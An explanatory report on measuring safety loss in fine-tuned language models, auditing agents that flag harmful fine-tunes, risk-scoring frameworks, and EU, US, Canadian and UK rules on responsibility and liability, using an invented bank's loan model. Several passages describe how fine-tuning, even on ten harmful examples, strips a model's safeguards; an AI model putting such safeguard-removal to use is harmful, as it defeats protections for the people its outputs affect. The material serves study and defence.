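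The agent then gave the fine-tuned model a score from 0 to 10 and justified it. Under the instructions, 0 to 2 meant minimal risk, 5 and 6 meant moderate risk, and 9 and 10 meant severe and systematic failures. The agent had to consider whether the model refused harmful requests, whether any of its answers were specific enough to help someone do harm, whether it responded harmfully to innocent questions, and whether the bad behaviour spread from one subject to others.

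Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful fine-tunes from published research and five harmless ones, all based on OpenAI's GPT models. Basic content filters could not detect the harmful ones. For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The researchers then chose a cut-off score above which an audit counted as a flag. With all the tools and a cut-off of 9, the agent flagged harmful models in 90 of the 160 audits (56.2%) and harmless models in one of the 100.

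| Tools | Harmful audits flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate | At a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions, standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions, adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Training data, questions, adapted test, summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four plus computer code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

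Access to the training data helped the agent most, because it gave the agent ideas about what to test. Questioning the models without seeing the data was nearly useless. The agent flagged each of the eight harmful models in at least some of its audits, but did worse when the training data looked harmless.

Detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are unstable. With 100 audits of harmless models, a single high score sets the cut-off. This is probably why detection drops from 47.7% to 4.2% when the agent gains a summary tool, then jumps to 56.2% when it can also run code. Detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate hardly change between the same sets of tools. If the agent had audited 100 different harmless models and raised one false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The 100 audits covered only five harmless models, so the uncertainty is larger.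 The headline result also comes from the best of nine sets of tools, which the researchers compared on the same models.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless models are tested. The agent tended to give high scores to a model fine-tuned on the links between proteins and disease, because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A hospital might therefore get more false alarms than the 1% figure suggests. Another harmless model, fine-tuned on Kashmiri text, sometimes answered harmful requests, although not very usefully. A company looking for attackers would consider that flag a false alarm, but it would be a correct finding for an organisation checking whether its safeguards had weakened. Banks and hospitals are more likely to face small, unintended losses of safety than deliberate attacks, and Egler and colleagues acknowledge that such losses remain hard for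 the agent to judge.

Repeating the audit catches more harmful models. When a lead agent reviewed ten separate audits and then investigated further, it flagged 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the models. A single agent with the same tools flagged 5.6%. Each basic audit cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, so ten would still be affordable. Developers have released much stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4 since the experiment, so a newer auditor would probably do better.

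### What a flag is worth

How far a company can trust a flag depends on how common harmful fine-tunes are, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose customers submit 10,000 fine-tunes and 100 of them are harmful. At the rates Egler and colleagues report, the agent would catch about 56 of the harmful ones, miss 44, and raise about 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless ones. About 36% of the 155 flags would be right.

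The general formula is

share of flags that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of fine-tunes that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 were harmful, about 5% of flags would be right. If 100 were harmful but the true false-alarm rate was 5%, there would be 495 false alarms and about 10% of flags would be right.

A company that cancelled every flagged job would turn away nearly two honest customers for each attacker it stopped. It would be better to have a person review each flagged model, since a flag raises the chance of harm from 1% to 36%. A clean result is weaker evidence. It would lower the chance of harm only from 1% to about 0.4%, because 44 of the 9,845 models without a flag would be harmful.

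The bank's position is different because it knows it didn't set out to build a harmful model, and it has good reason to expect some safety drift. It needs to know how large the change is and which borrowers it affects, so it would learn little from an alarm that only detects a change.

### Scoring the use

One way to score a model's use is Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions, which adds up points for risk. The government applies it to any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, so a department can't avoid it by having the model only recommend decisions to an official.

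The Australian state of New South Wales combines points with fixed rules in its AI risk framework. *Building Trust in Government AI*, by CSIRO, the national science agency that helped redesign the framework, separates intrinsic risks from design risks. Intrinsic risks come with the task, whether AI, ordinary software or a person does it. The framework treats a task as high-risk by default if it inherently involves health, safety or fundamental rights, or could do irreversible harm. Design risks depend on choices that the agency using the system can change, such as how much the system does on its own and whether people can challenge its decisions.

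After assessing intrinsic risks, the framework checks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. It then calculates a cumulative score and compares it with the earlier results to find disagreements. CSIRO explains that rules are consistent but can miss context, while poorly chosen thresholds can make scores inconsistent. The developers tested the framework on more than 2,400 use cases, but only 20 were reference cases with a known rating. The test is therefore better evidence that the framework reproduces accepted ratings than that systems rated high-risk do more harm.

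Under this approach, the bank could lower the design risk, for instance by having a loan officer review every refusal, but fine-tuning its model well wouldn't lower the intrinsic risk of lending.

### Scoring the whole deployment

Muhammad and Yow (2026), in *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, try to bring the use, the model and the evidence about it into one calculation. They begin with a Governance Risk Score (GRS) between 0 and 1:

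GRS = αU + Σⱼ βⱼmⱼ, with U = 1 − e^(−kLI)

L is the likelihood of harm, I its impact, and k a constant that sets how quickly the curve levels off. The sum covers five further ratings, m₁ to m₅, each with its own weight β: how sensitive the context is, what the law and the organisation require, how exposed the system is to attack, how uncertain its surroundings are, and how much risk remains after controls. The organisation chooses α and the five βs, which must add up to 1.

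Two further indices, also from 0 to 1, rate the organisation's evidence. The Traceability Adequacy Index (TAI) averages five items, including records of data and model versions and whether someone can reproduce the results. The Explainability Adequacy Index (EAI) is a weighted average of six, including whether explanations reflect the model's actual behaviour, stay stable under small changes to the input and make sense to the people who use them. The final Assurance Adequacy Score (AAS) uses the lower index:

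AAS = √(GRS × min(TAI, EAI))

A separate set of gates decides whether the system may go ahead. The required evidence rises with the risk.

| GRS | Minimum TAI | Minimum EAI | If it meets both | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.80 | 0.75 | Use with continuous monitoring and audits | Block |
| 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Use with controls | Block |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Sandbox only |
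| 0.30 to 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Sandbox only |
| Below 0.30 | none | none | Research sandbox only | n/a |

One of Muhammad and Yow's examples is a credit-scoring model with a GRS of 0.81, a TAI of 0.83 and an EAI of 0.75. The TAI and EAI both exceed 0.70, so the lender may use the model with controls. If the EAI dropped to 0.65, the gate would block the model. The framework's best feature is that a lender can't make up for poor explanations with good records.

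The Assurance Adequacy Score is less useful, and the gates don't depend on it. The credit model's score is about 0.78. If the same model, with the same evidence, posed a risk of only 0.40, its score would fall to 0.55. The score therefore rises with risk, and anyone who read it as a measure of readiness would prefer the riskier of two equally documented systems. The lowest tier is also odd, because a harmless mail-sorting tool with a GRS below 0.30 would have to stay in a research sandbox, while a lender could use its credit model with controls.

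Whether explanations are faithful to the model counts for only 20% of the explainability index (EAI), a weakness that matters more for high-risk uses. A system with a zero for faithfulness and full marks for everything else would have an EAI of 0.80, enough to pass even the strictest gate, though its stable, readable and carefully logged explanations could be false. Muhammad and Yow take the minimum of the two indices, which stops a high score on one from offsetting a low score on the other, but they average the items within each index, which allows the same kind of offsetting.

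Muhammad and Yow tested the framework on five simulated cases, using inputs they specified themselves. The cases illustrate the arithmetic but provide no evidence that systems which pass the gates do less harm. Muhammad and Yow leave testing this, and calibrating the weights and thresholds against real incidents, to future work.

### The rule for combining scores

Suppose the bank compares its fine-tuned model with the starting model and scores each adverse change out of 10. It gives unfair treatment of applicants a 7, leakage of personal data a 2, and compliance with harmful requests a 3. The average is 4 and the maximum is 7. If the bank's high tier starts at 5, the model is in that tier when the bank uses the maximum but not when it uses the average, even though the measurements are the same.

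Weighting the scores doesn't solve the problem. If the bank gives half the weight to unfair treatment and splits the rest equally, the result is 4.75, still below the high tier. With 60% for unfair treatment and 20% for each of the others, it is 5.2. A team that wanted a lower tier could also add an easy test, since a fourth score of 0 would bring the simple average down to 3 without making any borrower safer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire adds weighted points together, which also allows low-risk answers to offset high-risk ones.

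To choose a tier, the bank should use the highest of the model's risk scores or set a separate limit for each kind of harm. It shouldn't average the scores, because in lending one kind of safety usually can't compensate for the lack of another. An applicant whom the bank refuses because of her religion gains nothing from the model keeping account numbers secret. An average could still help the bank decide which of several models to examine first.

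The maximum also has a drawback, because it tends to rise as tests are added. If each of ten unrelated tests had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a serious problem, the chance of at least one false result would be about 40%. A bank that uses the maximum should repeat any test that decides the tier, preferably with a different measuring method.

Many organisations rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two, so a rare disaster (1 × 5) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). *Enterprise GRC Platform* (2026), a paper on scoring risks in company security, criticises this method for producing misleading rankings and for barely reflecting controls, since moving from no controls to the best available changes the score by fewer than three points out of 25. A bank that used this method would have little reason to pay for better controls.

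The ratings that go into the grid are also often guesses. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (2026) proposes breaking likelihood and impact down into specific criteria that an assessor can observe, partly because organisations tend to underestimate their own risks. The bank, for example, could replace an opinion that bias is "unlikely" with a count of how often the model changes its recommendation when only the applicant's sex changes.

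### Variation between identical runs

Repeating the same training can produce a noticeably different score. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two instruction datasets, five times each. They changed only the random seed between repeats, which determines the chance elements of training. They sent each resulting model 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion weights answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after four passes over the data. If a tier boundary lay at 75%, chance alone could put the model on either side of it.

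Part of that difference came from the way the models generated their answers. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and Fraser and colleagues set it to 0.7, which allows some variation. When they ran the same test five times on one unchanged model, the results still varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the models they started from. A higher temperature raised the average attack success rate for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral, the other model.

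The direction of the change was much more stable than its size. In every combination, fine-tuning made the models substantially more willing to answer harmful requests. A single run may be enough to detect a large loss of safety, but it is a poor basis for assigning a tier when the model's score is near a boundary. The bank should also rescore its model whenever it retrains it, even on the same loan files, because retraining changes the weights.

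An attack success rate also counts compliant answers without measuring how harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the hate speech that their models produced on request. After fine-tuning, some of Mistral's answers were extremely toxic, although the average score was only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One Llama answer that counted as compliance was essentially harmless.

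### Errors by automated judges

Researchers rarely have time to read thousands of answers, so they use another language model to assess them. Some use a general-purpose model as a judge, and others use a guard, which is a classifier trained to label answers as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning changes the style of a model's answers, and a judge can score a change in style as a change in safety. Its errors may therefore not cancel out when researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, as they largely would if the judge applied the same standard to both versions.

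Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 chat models on multiple-choice science questions, which are answered with a single letter. Some of the resulting models also answered harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For the most accurate version of the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of answers labelled harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard had misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

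The bank could have the same problem if it trained its model to reply only "approve" or "refuse". Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside the safety results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and a high value is a sign that the answers may be incoherent. The researchers also suggest rewriting safety tests to match the format of the model's task.

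A guard can still make errors when the answers are fluent. In the experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues (November 2026), a guard flagged 12.7 percentage points more of a model's Korean answers to harmful requests after fine-tuning, and three outside readers confirmed a smaller rise. The researchers also gave the model harmless requests. A guard that responded only to harm should have flagged about as many of these answers as before, but this guard flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean ones. If style caused that whole increase, the true rise on harmful requests would be about 7.2 points. This correction is rough because the harmless requests deliberately resembled harmful ones and nobody read the answers to them.

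Switching to another guard would not have solved the problem. Nikkumbh and colleagues labelled 30 Korean answers themselves and compared their labels with those of four automated judges. The guard they used agreed with them on 24 answers, which just met their 80% standard. The other three agreed on 18, 20 and 22.

Human readers disagreed too. One of the researchers read two sets of Korean answers from the main model without knowing which version had written them, and found no statistically clear rise in unsafe answers. With a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, the same reader marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 afterwards, while the guard's count rose from 31 to 66. Two later readers found a rise on a smaller set of the Granite answers. Human checks are still useful, but the bank should use several readers and report how far they agree.

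Small disagreements between judges can also be large compared with the effect being measured. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which tests a way to find tampering in fine-tuned models, two language models rated how well other models had done their tasks. They gave the same score to only 46% of the answers, but were within one point of each other on 99.7%. A one-point difference is large here because fine-tuning lowered the average score on a verse-writing task by only 0.81 to 0.89 points. Averaging over many answers evens out random disagreement, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently stricter with a particular kind of answer.

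### Tests that disagree

Even with a perfect judge, the bank would still have to choose which requests to send. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined 1,840 harmful requests from four sets and found that the choice of set could reverse the conclusion. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on maths problems, it gave harmful answers much less often than the starting model on one set and more often on another. A developer who reported only the first set could claim that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

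A risk score also depends on how a safe answer is defined. A model can answer a dangerous question without doing harm, for example by explaining the risks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore used one judge for compliance and another for harmfulness. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, and for the smallest Llama model the two often moved in opposite directions during training. A falling refusal rate is thus a reason to read the answers, but doesn't prove on its own that a model has become more harmful.

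The result can also depend on when in training the model is tested. In the same experiments, safety generally got worse during the first two passes over the data and recovered later. Fraser and colleagues, using other models and data, found that harmfulness stayed high or kept rising. An organisation should therefore test the exact version it will use, since an earlier version may be more or less safe.

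### What a defensible score would report

A single score hides most of these problems. A defensible report would start with the model version, the use and the date, and show the starting model's results next to those of the fine-tuned model. It would report the scores for data, behaviour and use separately, along with the rule for combining them, which the organisation should choose before it sees the results.

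Each behavioural score should come with a range that reflects variation across repeated tests, different judges and, if the bank retrains regularly, several training runs. Muhammad and Yow similarly suggest treating each input to their risk score as a spread of possible values, calculating the score many times with values drawn at random, and reporting the median and the 90th percentile, the level that 90% of the results do not exceed. This makes it easy to see whether a tier depends on an uncertain assumption, although the range covers only the uncertainties the assessors have thought of.

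For the bank, results from lending tests should carry more weight than general safety tests. Suppose it makes 500 pairs of loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. The starting model gives different recommendations for 2% of the pairs, and the fine-tuned model does so for 6% to 9%, depending on the test run and judge. If the high tier starts at 5%, the fine-tuned model belongs in it whichever run or judge the bank uses. Suppose the model also answers 18% to 31% of general harmful requests, where the high tier starts at 25%. Because that range crosses the boundary, the bank should use the higher tier until better measurements narrow the range.

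The report should also cover every language the bank uses with customers. It should include a check for incoherent answers, the guard's results on harmless requests, and a sample of answers read by people who don't know which model wrote each one. These checks add some cost, but the bank can reuse most of them each time it retrains.

Once its model is in use, the bank can collect better evidence than any test could give it in advance. Wang and colleagues checked their data scores against standard sets of harmful requests, Egler and colleagues used 13 models, and Muhammad and Yow used simulated cases, but none of them compared scores with the harm that models did in real use. The bank can record how often loan officers overturn its model's recommendations, which complaints succeed and which borrowers fail to repay. If models that scored 4 do as much harm as models that scored 7, the bank will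 need to change its tests or move the boundary of its high tier.

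## Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model in a high-risk use?

A bank can set the boundaries of its own risk tiers, but in the EU, the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, determines whether the bank's loan model counts as high-risk and which company must meet the obligations. The Act has separate rules for the AI system, which is the finished tool built for a particular purpose, and for the general-purpose model inside it, such as the open chat model that the invented bank downloaded. The bank can be fully responsible for the system without having any obligations for the model.

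### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must already check under EU product-safety law, as with much medical software. Or it may have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and judging an applicant's finances is a form of profiling. The bank's loan model is therefore high-risk even if a loan officer makes every final decision.

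In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to help companies and authorities apply Article 6. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes in the draft's *general principles* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy. Authorities will probably still start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it should record its reasons.

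### How a company becomes the provider

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and, under its own name, supplies it or puts it into service. A deployer, which uses a system, has fewer duties. The invented bank is both, because it built its own loan system around a downloaded model and uses that system itself. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that builds a system on someone else's model may likewise be the provider of that system.

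Fine-tuning matters more when a bank starts with someone else's finished system. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

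| What the bank does | Is the bank the system's provider? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes an open model and builds its own loan system around it | Yes, because it puts its own system into service |
| Fine-tunes a vendor's credit system in a way the vendor didn't plan for | Yes, if this affects compliance or changes the purpose |
| Retrains a vendor's credit system within limits the vendor assessed in advance | Usually not, so it remains a deployer |
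| Uses a general office assistant to assess loan applicants, with no training | Yes, because it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose |

A bank can therefore become a provider without changing the model's weights. It can also retrain a system repeatedly and remain a deployer if the vendor's conformity assessment covered the changes.

Responsibility is difficult to determine when unplanned fine-tuning leaves the system's purpose unchanged. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and fine-tuning can weaken either without the bank noticing. The bank would have to test the system before and after training to find out whether it has become a provider. The results may differ between identical training runs, so the bank's legal status could depend partly on chance. A cautious bank would assume that unplanned fine-tuning makes it the provider.

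When a company takes over as provider under Article 25, the original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use of its system, which it can do with one sentence in its terms of use.

A bank that downloads an open model may find it even harder to get information. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document them for companies that build on them. The European Commission says this duty does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires special permission above a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers about the information it needs, but a bank that downloaded a model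 from a public website would probably struggle to get one from the developer.

### What the provider must do, and when

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check its training data for errors and bias, and write technical documentation. The provider must also design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

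For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The bank would therefore certify its own fine-tuned model, so the quality of its tests is especially important. As a deployer, it must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

These duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law have until 2028. The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026).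 They were in force by 29 July, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 6 and 25, so the rules on classification and on changes of provider are also delayed.

The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, until someone significantly changes their design. A bank therefore has a reason to launch its loan model before December 2027. It is unclear whether fine-tuning the model again on newer loan files would count as a significant design change.

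The duties for providers of general-purpose models started earlier, applying to new models from 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A bank that fine-tunes a model in December 2026 therefore has to consider the rules for models before those for systems.

### The one-third compute test

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, as Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, as an indication of such a change. It considers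 the modifier the provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A common estimate for training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The formula uses 6 because, for each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes the text and about four when training works out how to adjust the weights. In one of the guidelines' examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations, which fits the formula.

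Suppose the bank's 8-billion-weight model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. The bank fine-tunes it on 10 million.

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The bank's share is about 0.00000067, or less than one millionth. LoRA would reduce it a little further, because training would not compute adjustments for the frozen weights.

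When fine-tuning doesn't change the model's size, the 6 and the number of weights cancel out. The test then depends only on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. To exceed a third, the bank would need more than 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion loan files at 500 tokens each.

If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. To reach even the lower threshold, the bank would have to train on about 690 billion tokens, or 69,000 times its actual data.

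If the bank did cross the threshold, using the model only internally would not exempt it. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for a process that affects people's rights. The bank would then have to document its modification, though not the whole model, adopt a copyright policy for its added data and publish a summary of that data.

### Whether compute is the right measure

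One advantage of a compute test is that a company can apply it before training starts. Another is that two people with the same records should get almost the same answer, which is not true of most safety scores. The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat small and large models equally, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

The measure also suits some of the duties it triggers. A company that trains a model on trillions of additional tokens has probably collected a great deal of other people's writing, so it makes sense to require a copyright policy and a summary of the data. These requirements would make little sense for every clinic that trains a model on a few thousand notes. Most modifiers have no duties as model providers under this test, which the European Commission presents as support for innovation.

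Compute is, however, a poor measure of safety. Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of chat models with only ten harmful examples. On the bank's model, a single pass over ten examples of 500 tokens each would take 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, about one three-billionth of the original training. The test does not depend on what the examples contain, so ten recipes count the same as ten equally long instructions for fraud.

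The Commission's broader criterion does not fully solve this problem, because a model that has lost its safeguards can have the same generality and capabilities as before. The loss might significantly change the systemic risk of a very powerful model, but the bank's model is far too small to be in that class. The Commission's two descriptions of the criterion also differ slightly. In the guidelines, the one-third threshold is "indicative", which leaves room to hold a modifier responsible below it, but in the FAQ, modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. A company could reasonably rely on the FAQ, although neither text is binding.

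The test also compares each modifier's compute separately with the original developer's, so three companies could modify a model one after another, each using a fifth of the original compute, without any of them reaching the threshold. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion today and says its approach may change as the technology and the market evolve.

The weakness matters less for high-risk uses, because the rules for systems apply regardless of how much compute the modifier used. The hypothetical bank is not a model provider, but from December 2027 it will be fully responsible for its loan system. The larger gap is for people who fine-tune a model and publish the weights without building a system or giving the model a high-risk purpose. Someone who removes an open model's safeguards with an afternoon of training and uploads the result would probably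 have no provider duties under either set of rules.

When a model is fine-tuned through an API, its developer keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the developer is considered the modifier, the customised version may be part of the original model's life cycle, in which case the developer's existing duties continue to cover it.

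### US bank supervision

US bank supervisors instead hold a bank responsible for the models it uses, whoever built them, and advise it on how to manage the risk. From 2011 that advice was in a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with revised guidance, SR 26-2, which ties the level of oversight to a model's materiality and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

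Under the SR 26-2 guidance, when a bank adapts a vendor's model to its own needs, good practice is to document, justify and evaluate the changes as part of validating the model. Validation should generally come before first use, and the principles still apply when the vendor keeps its code or data secret. This is sensible advice for anyone who fine-tunes a model, but the guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce output).

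It is not clear that this excludes every fine-tuned language model used for credit. The agencies do not define either term. They define a "model" as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A bank could use the same fine-tuned language model in three ways:

- **It recommends a decision and drafts the reasons.** This is generative AI in the ordinary sense, so the guidance almost certainly excludes it.
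- **It outputs only "approve" or "refuse".** It still generates text, although only one word. Even without the exclusion, a bare recommendation may not be a quantitative estimate.
- **It outputs only a probability of default.** If engineers have replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that produces a single number, it works much like a conventional credit score. The guidance arguably covers it.

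The invented bank's model falls under the first description. Oddly, a bank that replaced a simple statistical scorecard with a fine-tuned chat model, which is harder to explain, would move its lending decisions outside the guidance. The bank should follow the guidance anyway, because the reasons for validating a credit model don't depend on how it produces its answer.

The exclusion has limited legal effect. The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that an excluded model remains subject to the general expectations for risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management*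 (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a presidential order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it, and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

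Under the OCC's framework, a bank may reassess a system after a material change, and explainability is one factor it may consider, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Fine-tuning on new loan files would be a good reason to reassess. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, however, so an examiner can raise the issue but has no specific rule to enforce.

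Other supervisors have begun to examine banks' AI. By June 2026, regulators were asking about it during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

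When the federal agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they planned to ask for public comments "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's summary, described the request as still planned in July, and the request does not seem to have appeared since. Until the agencies define generative AI, a bank whose model outputs only a score will have to decide for itself whether the guidance applies.

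### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's OSFI avoids this problem by including AI and machine learning in its definition of a model, and its Guideline E-23 contains no general exclusion for generative AI. Once the guideline takes effect in May 2027, a Canadian bank would have to add the loan model to its list of models and give it a risk rating.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied its own principles for model risk since May 2024. They cover banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a model that recommends approving or refusing a loan can qualify even if it gives no number. On this point, the UK definition suits fine-tuned language models better than the US one, because the harm to a borrower doesn't depend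 on whether the output is a word or a percentage.

### Who should pay for the harm

These rules determine who must manage a model's risks, but not who must compensate people it harms. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove some claims, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

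Under this directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as if it were the manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. This defence works for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it would be much harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because even LoRA can alter every entry in a weight matrix, and nobody can easily divide the model's behaviour into old and new parts.

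The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss. A patient injured by a hospital's fine-tuned model might therefore have a claim, but a borrower who suffered only discrimination or financial loss would have to rely on other laws.

California's legislature took a different approach in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill covered only extremely large models and catastrophic harms. It would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over versions that other people fine-tuned. Responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. For a model at the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, that compute limit is 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one third. Below that level, the bill would have kept the developer responsible for the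 modified model, whereas the Commission's guidelines only establish that the modifier is not its provider.

The argument for holding the fine-tuner liable for harm is that it chooses the data and the use, and only it can test the finished model on its own borrowers or patients. Developers of open models also can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. If they had to pay for every harmful modification, some would stop releasing weights, and banks and hospitals would have fewer models to choose from.

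But the developer is better placed to find weaknesses in the starting model, and it knows that customers will fine-tune the model. Research shows that even harmless training can weaken safeguards, so the developer can foresee that risk. If only the fine-tuner were liable, the developer would have little financial reason to make the safeguards more durable, and a small clinic that fine-tuned the model might be unable to pay for the harm.

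Liability would be fairer if it depended on what each party could have tested or prevented. The developer would be responsible for failures that commonly follow ordinary fine-tuning and that it neither tested for nor warned about. The fine-tuner would be responsible for bad data, an unsuitable use, or failing to test the result. A developer that offers fine-tuning through an API should bear a larger share than one that only publishes weights, because it runs the training and could audit each finished model for a few dollars before handing it over.

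## What explanations does the law already require for automated decisions?

Whoever is responsible for a fine-tuned model may have to explain its decisions, and different people need different explanations. When a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a loan, an applicant who is refused needs to know why, so that she can correct a mistake or challenge the decision. The loan officer who checks the model's recommendations needs to know when to distrust them. A regulator or auditor needs records that show whether the bank's explanations are true and whether it treats different groups of borrowers fairly.

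### Automated decisions under the GDPR

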